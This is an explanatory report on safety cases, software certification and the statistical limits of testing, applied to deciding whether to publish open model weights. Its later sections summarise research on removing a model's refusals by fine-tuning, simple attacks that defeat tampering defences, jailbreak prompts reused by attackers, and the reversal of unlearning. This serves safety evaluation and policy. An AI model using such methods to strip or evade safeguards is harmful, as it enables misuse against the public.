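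The project was less successful at finding out why the objectives are sufficient. For many of them, neither the standard nor its supporting documents gave a reason, so Holloway and Graydon could write only that meeting the objectives was enough. Members of the committee that wrote DO-178C agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but often disagreed about why. This may partly explain why developers report that different assessors ask for different things.

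So a prescriptive standard does contain a safety argument, but a committee made it once for everyone and left much of it unstated. That can work well when each new product resembles earlier ones that have proved safe, but it would work less well for frontier AI, where a committee would have little experience to draw on. Regulators can also combine the two kinds of rule. Britain and Australia do this for offshore oil, as Wilkinson notes in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, and Lord Cullen's inquiry into Piper Alpha recommended it. An AI regulator could likewise require certain tests and records from every developer and ask each one to argue why they are enough for its model.

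### A safety case that missed the danger

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had touched a very hot pipe. The Nimrod had a safety case, completed about eighteen months before the accident. It had taken nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the official inquiry quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

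Charles Haddon-Cave led that inquiry, which published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). As Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, the military had outsourced the whole safety case to the aircraft's manufacturers. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base took no part in it, and few knew it existed. About 40% of the risks in the case remained open or poorly controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The case also failed to address the lack of a fire suppression system in a compartment where fuel could meet hot pipes.

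The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for thirty years. But the aircraft had aged, fuel leaks had come to seem normal, and the military was using it much more heavily than before. Haddon-Cave calls such safety cases "self-fulfilling prophesies" because their writers set out to show that an aircraft was safe rather than to find what might make it unsafe.

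He considers safety cases invaluable when people use them properly, and he did not conclude that the military should abandon them. He recommended shorter documents called "risk cases", written in-house with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. Writing the case in-house is compatible with independent review. People who know a system well should write its case, and reviewers with no stake in the system should then look for flaws in it.

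Nimrod was an extreme example, so it would be unfair to judge every safety case by it, but it was not isolated. Haddon-Cave notes that Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had already heard similar complaints about railway safety cases, including unnecessary detail, reliance on outside consultants, and audits that checked the paperwork but not what was happening in practice.

### Leveson's objections and the replies

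Nancy Leveson, a software safety researcher at MIT, opposes safety cases more generally as a basis for regulation. She explained why in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and summarised her position in a mailing-list discussion of a newspaper article (Leveson, 2014, *NYTimes*). Her main concern is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports existing beliefs. An engineer who has to argue that a system is safe tends to notice the evidence that it is, and a reviewer who reads a well-written argument may make the same mistake.

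Leveson also doubts that regulators could judge whatever kind of argument a company chose to make, since few people with the necessary expertise would work for a government salary. When she wrote, Norway had about 100 people checking 105 offshore installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500. An AI regulator would face the same difficulty, and it would have to compete with AI companies for staff.

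Wilkinson, who worked as a regulator on Britain's offshore safety regime, replies that a strong regulator is the remedy for confirmation bias. He also disputes Leveson's statement that offshore oil and some other industries with safety cases have had much higher accident rates, and says she gave no source for it. Leveson points out that civil aviation and the US Navy's submarine safety programme have excellent records without safety cases. But Wilkinson thinks detailed rules suit the submarines because one organisation runs a fairly uniform fleet, whereas oil platforms differ widely. By that reasoning, AI models are more like the platforms.

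Neither side has strong evidence about results. Wilkinson cites a 2003 review that found good support for the view that safety cases improve how companies identify hazards, but he agrees that rigorous studies are scarce. Major accidents are too rare, and industries differ in too many other ways, for a simple comparison of accident rates to settle the question. In the same discussion, Andrew Rae, a safety researcher at the University of York, saw no reason why a properly made safety case should be worse than prescriptive rules, but he was not convinced that any industry, except possibly rail, consistently made safety cases properly.

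Supporters now take confirmation bias seriously. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call it a credible objection, and Hobbs reports research suggesting that avoiding it completely is extremely difficult or even impossible. The main remedy is to make people look for reasons the case might be wrong and record what they find. In the method Hawkins proposes, the developer stops after each new layer of the argument and looks for two kinds of challenge. A rebuttal is evidence that a claim is false, such as a past failure of a kind the developer called impossible. An undercutting challenge weakens the support for a claim without showing that it is false, such as evidence that the developer tested a different version of the pump. The developer then has to answer the challenge, change the argument or change the product.

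A team could still reduce this to a formality by recording only the objections it can answer. Outsiders who get credit for finding flaws would be harder to satisfy. Hawkins adds independent review as a later stage but demonstrates the method only on a simplified pump, so its effect on real products is unknown.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

Proposals for AI safety cases mostly use three kinds of argument, which Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) describe in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*.

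- **Inability:** the model is not capable of causing the harm.
- **Control:** the model is capable of it, but safeguards prevent it.
- **Trustworthiness:** the model is capable of it, but people can rely on the model not to do it.

Barrett and colleagues examine an inability argument about cyberattacks. Its top claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Two claims support this one. The first is that the model would not make attackers more effective at conventional attacks in any realistic setting, "even absent safeguards", and the second is that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

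A reader also needs to know how much confidence to place in a safety case. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a weather forecast. If a forecaster says tomorrow will be sunny, and such forecasts are right 95% of the time, the 95% describes how reliable the forecast is, not how much sun there will be. Similarly, 95% confidence in a safety case leaves a 5% doubt that the argument adequately supports its claim, which is different from a 5% chance of catastrophe.

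They applied this to a small fragment of the cyber case with seven parts, all of which had to hold. To reach 95% confidence in the fragment, they needed 99.3% confidence in each part, because 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. With 95% confidence in each part, confidence in the fragment would be only about 70%. A complete safety case has many more parts. The calculation assumes that the parts are independent and that the case fails if any one of them fails, so a developer could do better by supporting the same claim in several ways. Two independent arguments that each justified 90% confidence would together justify 99%. But two arguments from one company could easily share a mistake, as Knight and Leveson's separately written programs did.

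The probabilities are also hard to justify. Barrett and colleagues asked several language models to act as experts and estimate them, which makes the process easier to repeat but does not show that the estimates are right. They found the exercise more useful for exposing weak points in an argument than for producing a credible total. They also recommend having people from outside the company look for flaws.

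Google DeepMind's published framework requires, at one level of protection, a safety case for keeping the number of incidents below a set limit, according to McDermid and colleagues. They object that, for harms as severe as those in the framework, any number above zero seems highly undesirable. They suggest counting each safeguard intervention as an incident, so that several safeguards would have to fail before anyone came to harm. This could work for a hosted model, but the developer of an open-weight model could count neither the harms nor the interventions.

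General practice in 2026 is some way behind these proposals. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports uneven adoption even of model cards and system cards, which describe a model's intended uses and limits. Most organisations also do not list possible misuses systematically. A card can supply evidence for a safety case, but it does not replace its argument.

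### A short case for publishing weights

A developer that tried to write a safety case for the claim "publishing these weights adds no unacceptable risk" would have to give up most of its arguments from control. It could not rely on external safeguards, such as filters and account bans, or on being able to withdraw the model. Refusals trained into the model would count only to the extent that they survive tampering. An argument that the model is trustworthy would help address accidents with unaltered copies, but not misuse by criminals, who can retrain the model.

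That leaves inability and marginal risk. The sketch below concerns deliberate misuse of an invented model. It covers one exact set of weights, which anyone can run on any hardware, with no filter and with any fine-tuning and tools they choose. "Adds" means compared with the models people can already obtain, and "unacceptable" means above a limit set before the tests.

| Step | Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
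|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer has identified the serious ways to misuse the model | A study of threats by the developer and outside specialists | A serious misuse that is missing from the list |
| 2 | Even after tampering, the model offers little help beyond what is already available | Tests on altered copies and on existing models | A more skilful team gets much more out of the model |
| 3 | Step 2 will stay true as tools and techniques improve | The margin by which the altered copies fell short, and past gains from better tools | A new technique that makes old copies dangerous |
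| 4 | The remaining risk is below the limit | An estimate of likely harm that includes the doubts about steps 1 to 3 | An estimate that is too low |

The cyber argument that Barrett and colleagues examined is a good starting point for step 2 because it already assumes that the safeguards are gone. For open weights, it would also need to cover new skills, since fine-tuning can add these as well as remove a model's refusals. Developers can do step 1, though most organisations have yet to do it systematically.

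Step 3 is the weakest because tests can only show what people achieved with the model at the time of testing, and the copies will still be available when people have better tools and more computing power. Barrett and colleagues expect high confidence to be particularly hard to reach where it depends on judgements about the future. Developers of closed models have the same difficulty, but when a new technique appears they can revise the safety case and then change or withdraw the model. An open-weight developer can still revise the safety case, but can't change or withdraw the copies people have already downloaded.

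Someone who favours publication could reply that step 3 matters less over time, because criminals will have little reason to use the old model if a more capable open-weight model appears in six months. This argument is often reasonable, but it depends on other developers releasing models that are at least as dangerous, and small additions to risk accumulate through such releases.

The weakness of step 3 also limits confidence in the whole case. If a reviewer had 99% confidence in each of the other three steps but only 80% in step 3, confidence in the case would be about 78%. Perfect evidence for the other three would raise it only to 80%.

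Barrett and colleagues suggest that a developer may be able to be more confident in a weaker claim, such as a limit on the probability of damage above a certain sum. The developer of a closed model could also limit its claim to the next six months and then review it. That would be little use for open weights, because copies will still exist when the claim expires. An open-weight developer can instead look for a larger margin in step 2. If the altered model falls far short of being dangerous, tools would have to improve a great deal before step 3 failed, whereas a small margin gives the developer little basis for claiming that the weights will remain safe.

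## How much can testing prove, and do these regimes work?

Testing can show that software fails less than once in several thousand tries, but it cannot show that a flight computer will fail less than once in a billion hours. Regulators of the most critical software therefore rely heavily on evidence about how developers built and checked it. Airliners have an excellent safety record under this approach, though nobody knows how much certification contributed to it. Testing can prove even less about AI models, because some people will deliberately look for inputs that make a model fail.

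### The rule of three

Suppose a program passes n independent tests in a row. If it fails each test with probability p, the chance of n passes is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, statisticians set this chance at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons for n above 30. A surgeon who has performed 100 operations without a particular complication can be 95% confident that the risk is below 3%, and it may be much lower.

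The rule also works for hours of operation.

| Target failure rate | Clean record needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 500 demands (the reactor shutdown system described earlier) | 1,500 demands |
| 1 in 10,000 demands (the least strict rate in SIL 4) | 30,000 demands |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million hours, or about 3,400 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |

Engineers can simulate 1,500 reactor emergencies, so testing can support the first target. Running many copies of the software at once shortens the time needed to test against the last target, but not enough. Even if the fleet described earlier completed its 90 million flight hours without a software failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would be one in 30 million hours, still 33 times the target.

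### Why regulators turn to process evidence

In 1993 two pairs of researchers each concluded that engineers could not get round this limit. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. On average, a single copy would run for over a million years before failing, and 10,000 copies tested at once would run for 114 years before the first failure.

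Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the improvement that came with each repair to an experimental program, whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to under 0.1% as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would take more than 300,000 years to appear.

A vote among separately written programs does not solve the problem either. Knight and Leveson had already shown that such programs can share faults, and Butler and Finelli add that no feasible test could rule out shared faults at the level required. If two programs fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. Engineers who then assumed the failures were independent could underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

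Systems that rarely receive inputs are easier to test. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to the one-in-a-billion level would take about 16 months. A flight control computer receives ten or more inputs a second, so this does not help aviation much. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case.

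Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered a program that has run for t hours without failing. They calculated that an observer with no prior opinion of the program should put its chance of running another s hours without failure at t/(t + s). After 1,000 hours without failure, it has a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000, but only about a 0.1% chance of surviving another million. To be more confident than this, an observer needs other good reasons to trust the program.

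The developer's track record is one such reason, but it is also limited. If all ten systems built with a method have succeeded, a similar calculation puts the chance that the next one will succeed at 11/12, or about 92%. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining test results with a good track record helps, but leaves a gap of several orders of magnitude.

Process evidence therefore does not prove the one-in-a-billion figure either. Regulators use this evidence because careful reviews and tests remove errors, even if nobody can calculate the resulting failure rate.

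Some people have cited Littlewood and Strigini's argument to defend this practice, but the two disagreed with that use of it when they returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They argued that a regulator who cannot confirm that a system meets its target should admit it, and then either accept the system with limited confidence, reject it, or openly set a weaker target. This is good advice for AI regulators too, since a demanding target that nobody can check mainly provides false reassurance.

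Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, describes a way to connect process evidence with failure rates. Careful development raises the chance that a program is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure. The probability of failure is then at most

P(imperfect) × P(fails, if imperfect).

Suppose a nuclear regulator wants a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 and accepts that good development leaves only a 10% chance of any dangerous fault. Testing then only has to support a rate of 1 in 100, which takes 300 clean tests instead of 3,000. The 10% is hard to justify, however. This reasoning barely helps language model developers, because nobody could plausibly claim that a current model has a good chance of having no dangerous faults.

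### Applying the rule to an AI model

Suppose a developer tests a model on 10,000 prompts sampled from ordinary use, and none of them produces a dangerous answer. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 0.03%. If people use the model a million times a day, that result is still consistent with up to 300 dangerous answers a day. To lower that bound to one a day, the developer would need to test three million prompts without a dangerous answer.

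Three million trials are feasible for a model, since computers can run many prompts at once. But a person or an automated grader has to judge every answer. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that as computing gets cheaper, the main doubt shifts from whether there are enough tests to whether the judge is reliable. If an automated grader misses one dangerous answer in five at random, the bound from 10,000 clean trials rises to 0.0375%, or 375 answers a day. If it always misses a certain kind of dangerous answer, the trials provide no bound for that kind.

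The test prompts must also resemble the real ones. Suppose a model gives dangerous answers only to questions about one industrial chemical, which make up one in 100,000 real prompts. A test of 10,000 prompts would probably include none of them, but workers at a factory that uses the chemical might ask about it many times a day.

Attackers cause a bigger problem because they choose the inputs. If the true failure rate is 0.03%, an attacker who tries 10,000 ordinary prompts has a 95% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer. A skilled attacker would need far fewer. An attacker who finds a prompt that works can reuse and share it, so the model might fail almost every time for people who want it to fail, while the average failure rate hardly changes. The developer of a hosted model might notice 10,000 suspicious attempts, but nobody monitors a downloaded copy.

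The rule of three assumes that the system in use is the one that passed the tests, so the original trials do not apply to a retrained model. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair could make a program. They were writing about programmers who were trying to improve it, whereas people who fine-tune a model to remove its refusals are trying to make it less safe.

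A developer could instead count each team of attackers as one trial. If 100 teams independently tried to get dangerous help from altered copies and all failed, the upper bound on the success rate of similar teams would be 3%. But if 1,000 such teams downloaded the model, as many as 30 could still succeed at that rate, and a single team could publish its method for everyone else. The bound would also stop holding as new tools made later teams more capable than the 100 tested. Clean trials are therefore a reasonable way to bound the risk of accidents in ordinary use, but a poor way to bound the risk of misuse.

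### A proposal to certify AI statistically

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a certificate for AI systems based on sampling. A regulator would first set an acceptable failure rate and define the range of inputs the certificate covers. The developer would then test whether the system stays below that rate. For a car's pedestrian detector, the test would have four steps:

1. Select images in which the system correctly recognises a pedestrian.
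2. Make many slightly altered versions of each image, for example with added glare or scratches on the lens, and record how strongly the system favours a wrong answer.
3. Check that these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and use the curve to estimate how often an alteration would cause a mistake.
4. Average the estimates over all the images and add a margin for sampling error.

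The proposal has several advantages. The regulator has to set the acceptable level of risk publicly before seeing the results. Outsiders can repeat the test without access to the model's weights, and a developer who materially updates the system has to run it again. The statistical method's estimates also came within 1% of exact calculations on networks of 300 neurons.

Levy and Perl use aviation's one-in-a-billion hourly rate as the target for their braking example, but they report no measured results for it. They calculate the margin in step 4 with Hoeffding's inequality, which they admit is very conservative. Keeping the margin to one in a billion with 99% confidence would take about 2.3 billion billion images, or about 73,000 years of testing at a million images a second. A simpler test that counted only passes and failures would need about 4.6 billion images without a mistake, but a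 developer would struggle to collect that many independent images representative of real driving.

The method is also less suited to language models. When Levy and a different group of colleagues tested them on text with random typing errors, the scores often did not follow a bell curve, so the formal guarantee no longer applied. The estimates were still accurate (in one case, 94.44% against a true figure of 94.61%), but an error of 0.17 percentage points is far too large for confirming a very low failure rate.

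A more modest target would be easier to test. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, expects aviation regulators to require numerical targets for machine-learning components as well as the usual process evidence. His example is a system that recognises no-entry signs while an aircraft is taxiing. Because the pilots are also looking for the signs, a failure would be minor, and the target for the component is about 2 failures in 10,000 flights. By the rule of three, 15,000 flights without a failure would support that target.

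Levy and Perl exclude deliberate attacks and inputs outside the declared range. Their certificate could help a hospital that uses an unaltered open-weight model for one narrow task. A developer could not use it to determine whether the weights are safe to publish, and every fine-tuned version would need its own certificate.

### What the aviation record leaves out

Rushby wrote in 2011 that no crash in passenger service had been ascribed to software error. Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, made a similar claim about aircraft losses, when more than 22,000 certified jets were in service. Levy and Perl repeated the claim in 2026, citing Rushby, but by then MCAS had contributed to the two 737 MAX crashes.

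No airliner appears to have crashed because certified software departed from its requirements. That is a considerable achievement for DO-178C and its predecessors, whose purpose is to make software match its requirements. But it does not cover cases in which the requirements themselves were dangerous, as with MCAS, which relied on a single sensor because Boeing had designed it that way.

One of those cases closely resembles the earlier ground spoiler example. In 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw, and two people died. The software had delayed the spoilers because the aircraft did not yet meet the specified conditions for having landed. Daniels cites the accident as an example of software that correctly implemented an unsafe requirement, and he found the same problem in most incidents in a published collection. Rushby likewise traces essentially all failures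 of flight software to faulty requirements and none to programming errors.

Pilots also deserve some of the credit for the record. In August 2005 a Boeing 777 leaving Perth warned its crew that it was both flying too fast and about to stall. A software flaw had let the aircraft keep using a failed sensor. The aircraft climbed 2,000 feet before the pilot regained control and landed safely. From incidents like this, Rushby estimates that recent flight software may fail about once in 10 million hours or more often, at least 100 times the one-in-a-billion rate. Daniels worries that aviation has relied less on its automation than people suppose, and that crews are becoming less able to cope when it fails.

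Aviation's methods would help an AI developer with the part of the problem that aviation has largely solved. They work best when engineers can write down exactly what the software should do, which nobody has managed for a general-purpose language model.

### Whether certification deserves the credit

The most thorough assessment of whether these regimes work is the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007). The FAA and three other US government bodies sponsored the study, partly because of uncertainty about the value of certification, according to Rushby's slides *Sufficient Evidence?*. The council found a "pervasive lack of evidence" about how often software fails, which development methods work and what certification achieves. It called some claims of extraordinary reliability "unsubstantiated, and perhaps irresponsible" because they rested only on the developer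 having followed a certain process.

The council accepted that aviation software has an excellent record, but it did not accept that this shows DO-178B's requirements are necessary or worth their cost. It cited German and Mooney's comparison of software certified to levels A and B, which found no discernible difference in the number of remaining anomalies, many of them serious. In a survey the council also cited, 71% of respondents said that MC/DC, the main extra test at level A, rarely or never revealed errors.

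These findings are suggestive, but they do not show that the extra work is useless. Programs in the comparison were not randomly assigned to levels, and level A software may be harder to write. Rushby points out that MC/DC also forces developers to write detailed requirements and exposes code that should not be there, so the number of errors it finds during testing understates its value.

The council thought the aviation industry's safety culture was probably responsible for much of its success, and that DO-178B might help mainly by encouraging that culture. Rushby mentions several other possible causes. Investigators examine every accident thoroughly, a few experienced companies do most of the development, and new generations of aircraft come 10 or 20 years apart and closely resemble the old ones. AI developers release new models every few months and have nothing comparable to aviation's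 accident investigations.

Security certification has a much worse record, and it is arguably the closer precedent for AI misuse because it also has to deal with attackers. The National Research Council examined the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating software security. Microsoft spent many millions of dollars on the evaluation of Windows 2000, yet users still encountered many vulnerabilities. For Windows Server 2003, Microsoft analysed likely threats and used automated tools to find coding errors. That version had about half the rate of critical vulnerabilities of Windows 2000, even before it had gone through any Common Criteria evaluation. The evaluators had concentrated on security features such as access controls, but attackers looked for weaknesses anywhere in the product.

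The council's figures on medical devices show the danger of modifying software after its original development. In a US study covering 1992 to 1998, faulty software caused 242 of the 3,140 recalls, and in 192 of those cases a later modification had introduced the fault. The manufacturers who made those changes had a legal duty to keep their products safe, which most people who modify an open-weight model do not have.

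Later work has added little data on costs or benefits. Verifying aircraft software can cost up to seven times as much as the rest of its development, but nobody has published a comparable figure for the accidents this prevents. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini still found little hard evidence that recommended practices work, and no agreement on what following IEC 61508 implies about a system's reliability. Rushby concludes in *Explaining Software Certification* that certification seems to work for aircraft, trains and nuclear power, and perhaps less well for medical devices, but that the reasons are unclear.

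Daniels proposes an experiment in which one team would verify an existing open-source program, such as the encryption library OpenSSL, to level D. Another team would verify it to level C and then do the extra work for levels B and A. Researchers would compare the defects found at each level with the effort required. He fears that without such data, companies trying to save money will drop a requirement that turns out to prevent accidents. Regulators who want to borrow from DO-178C for AI also have to choose among its objectives without knowing which ones have kept aircraft safe.

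## What has to be tested before model weights are published?

A developer has to test the version of a model it plans to publish and the versions other people could make from its weights. People who alter a published model do not have to repeat the developer's checks, although they would if they altered aircraft software. Nobody can test every possible version, so the developer first has to state how much skill, data and computing power it assumes an attacker has. It can then measure what a team with those resources can make the model do. The result is a lower bound on what attackers could achieve, because a better team or a later technique may achieve more.

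### Setting the attacker's budget

The claim that a model is safe even after fine-tuning means little unless it specifies the attacker's resources, because a company with a data centre can fine-tune a model far more extensively than a student with one graphics card. Twelve frontier developers had published safety policies by April 2026, and Zhang (2026) collected their descriptions of possible attackers in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. One of the most specific came from the AI company Magic, which described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Other policies used labels such as "low-skilled" and "well-resourced" without explaining them, and some did not describe an attacker.

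Zhang proposes that developers describe attackers by six attributes and commit to that description before testing. This would stop a developer from deciding, after a bad result, that the attacker in the test was unrealistically strong. The table applies the six attributes to an invented case.

| Attribute | Team that alters the model | Person who uses the altered copy |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Can retrain a large model | Can install and run a downloaded model |
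| Prior domain knowledge | Has a specialist adviser | Took an introductory biology course |
| Organisational capacity | Ten people | One person |
| Operational infrastructure | Rented data-centre computers | One rented server |
| Financial capacity | $5 million | $10,000 |
| Time horizon | Six months | One year |

The table has two columns because one person may alter a model and another may misuse it. Tse and colleagues divide possible attackers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors comparable to an AI developer. They argue that the interaction between these groups matters more than any one group, since ordinary users can download a model that a professional team has altered. A developer worried about misuse by novices should therefore still test what an expert team could do to the model.

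The expert team may not even mean harm. The evaluation organisation METR (2025) gives the example of a biology start-up that extensively retrains a model for its own research and then publishes the new weights. The start-up might have far more money and data than any terrorist group, and its model might be much better at dangerous biology than the original.

A dollar budget also goes out of date. If the price of computing halved every two years, the team's $5 million would buy four times as much retraining after four years, and the original weights would still be available.

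### What refusals conceal

The simplest test measures the model without external safeguards such as filters, since anyone who downloads the weights can leave them out. The model's built-in refusals still affect the result. When OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on written questions about biological threats, the model scored zero because it refused to answer. A copy that OpenAI trained to comply and to perform better at biology beat the approximate expert score of 20%. A developer therefore has to find out whether a low score means that the model lacks the knowledge or only that it refuses to share it.

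Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, call the difference the safety gap. They define it as the difference in "effective dangerous capabilities" between a model with its safeguards intact and the same model without them. Because no public test contains realistic dangerous questions with expert answers, and publishing one could itself be dangerous, they estimate the capability from two separate measurements:

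effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions on related but harmless knowledge that the model gets right. Compliance is the share of openly harmful requests that it answers.

Two models can look almost equally harmless with their safeguards on but differ widely once the safeguards are removed. Suppose a small model has an accuracy of 30% and a large one 80%, and each complies with 5% of harmful requests before its safeguards are removed and 95% afterwards. The small model's effective capability, its accuracy multiplied by its compliance rate, rises 27 percentage points, from 1.5% to 28.5%. The large model's rises 72 points, from 4% to 76%.

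Dombrowski and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They tested the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, which range from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), and the gap widened as the models got larger. Tests of the unaltered model are therefore most misleading for the largest models, which matter most. But the measure is crude. A model that knows nothing but complies with 95% of requests would still score about 24% on four-option questions, because it can guess a quarter of the answers correctly. The measure is more useful for comparing models than for deciding whether one is dangerous.

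### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A more demanding test measures how capable a model becomes when a skilled team trains it for harmful work. OpenAI ran such a test before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how the company examined whether attackers could fine-tune the model to reach its "High" capability level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. In biology, a model at this level would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI also examined whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

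Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker who had machine-learning expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI's staff played this role using the company's best training methods.

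They first trained a version that almost never refused requests and was otherwise about as capable as the original. They then trained two more versions to be as good as possible in one field each, one in biology, with a web browser, and the other in cybersecurity. The main comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High.

| Area | Test | Result for the altered model |
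|---|---|---|
| Biology | Unwritten practical knowledge | One point above o3 |
| Biology | Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Below o3 and below the expert baseline |
| Biology | Four tests by the non-profit SecureBio | About level with o3 on average |
| Cybersecurity | Professional-level hacking puzzles | Slightly above the original model, within the margin of error, and below o3 |
| Cybersecurity | Attacks on five simulated networks | No successes without hints, the same as o3 |

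The extra training helped much more in biology than in cybersecurity. Most of the gain in biology came from ending refusals and from the browser. In cybersecurity, the original model had never refused, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Many of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early. None of the several other methods Wallace and colleagues tried raised the cybersecurity scores by more than four percentage points. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached High in either area.

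This was a serious attempt, because few attackers in 2025 could have matched OpenAI's training methods. But Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why it may not have reached the model's full capability. Their training sets were small and had gaps. For example, they contained no real, previously unknown software vulnerabilities. The team also gave the model fairly simple tools and did not try to restore the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

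Outsiders cannot fully check the conclusion either. METR reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI counted nine as adopted. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six most urgent ones, such as training the model on tasks closer to the key biology test. In the sixth, METR asked for clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not share them. Readers can see that the altered model scored below o3 on most tests, but not what scores would have led OpenAI to withhold the weights.

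The reassuring result also applies only to one model at one time. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), summarising the conclusions of an expert meeting in Singapore, report that by July 2026 AI systems had outperformed PhD-level experts on some benchmarks of capabilities relevant to biological and chemical misuse. A developer today can reuse OpenAI's method but needs to apply it to its own model.

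### How long built-in safeguards last

A developer that relies on a built-in safeguard has to show that it survives tampering. Researchers usually measure this in fine-tuning steps, each a small update to the weights. Designers often report that their defence withstands thousands or tens of thousands of steps. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best ones withstand only several hundred, according to Casper and colleagues. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) also notes that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse "unlearning", which aims to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model.

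One reason for the difference is that designers tend to train a defence against a narrow class of attacks and then test it against similar ones, while a real attacker can try something else. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried to correct for this with a common set of tests. They applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, including five with special defences. For each model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result.

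They counted a result only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning. Without this rule, an attack can appear to succeed by producing a model that agrees to every request but is no longer very useful. When they dropped the rule, one model's score on that test fell from 59% to 18%.

Hossain and colleagues rated harmfulness from 0 to 1, according to how fully and convincingly a model answered harmful requests. Each of the 21 models scored at least 0.74 under the attack that worked best against it. These models had at most 8 billion parameters, but in smaller trials, models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters scored 0.86 or more.

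How good a defence looked depended heavily on the strength of the attack. Under a weak attack, one defence reduced a model's harmfulness after tampering from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength attack, none of the versions in the same experiment scored below 0.82. Another defence lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but the defended model's general score was only 0.18, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended one, so few people would want to use it.

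Resistance to fine-tuning is not enough, because simpler attacks that involve no training can still succeed. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested two defences against such attacks, and success rates rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. Casper and colleagues list other modifications that researchers have not yet tested properly against these defences, including merging two models and compressing one.

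The number of steps is also a poor measure of how difficult an attack is. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training data might be a bigger obstacle, but nobody knows how much bigger. A developer should report durability in money, time and expertise as well as in steps. It should also have people who did not design the safeguard try to break it. Until a safeguard passes such a test, the developer should assume attackers can remove it.

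### Filtering the training data

Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens, or pieces of words. They trained one model on all the data, and for the others they removed documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats. In some cases a second AI system reviewed the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. The strictest filter removed between 8% and 9% of documents, many of them harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

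The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tasks but much worse on questions about biology relevant to weapons. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of material about that biology, more than ten times as much as the best defences added after training could withstand. Filtering therefore looked like the most durable safeguard available, and in July 2026 Bengio and colleagues' Singapore report still described it as the hardest to remove after release.

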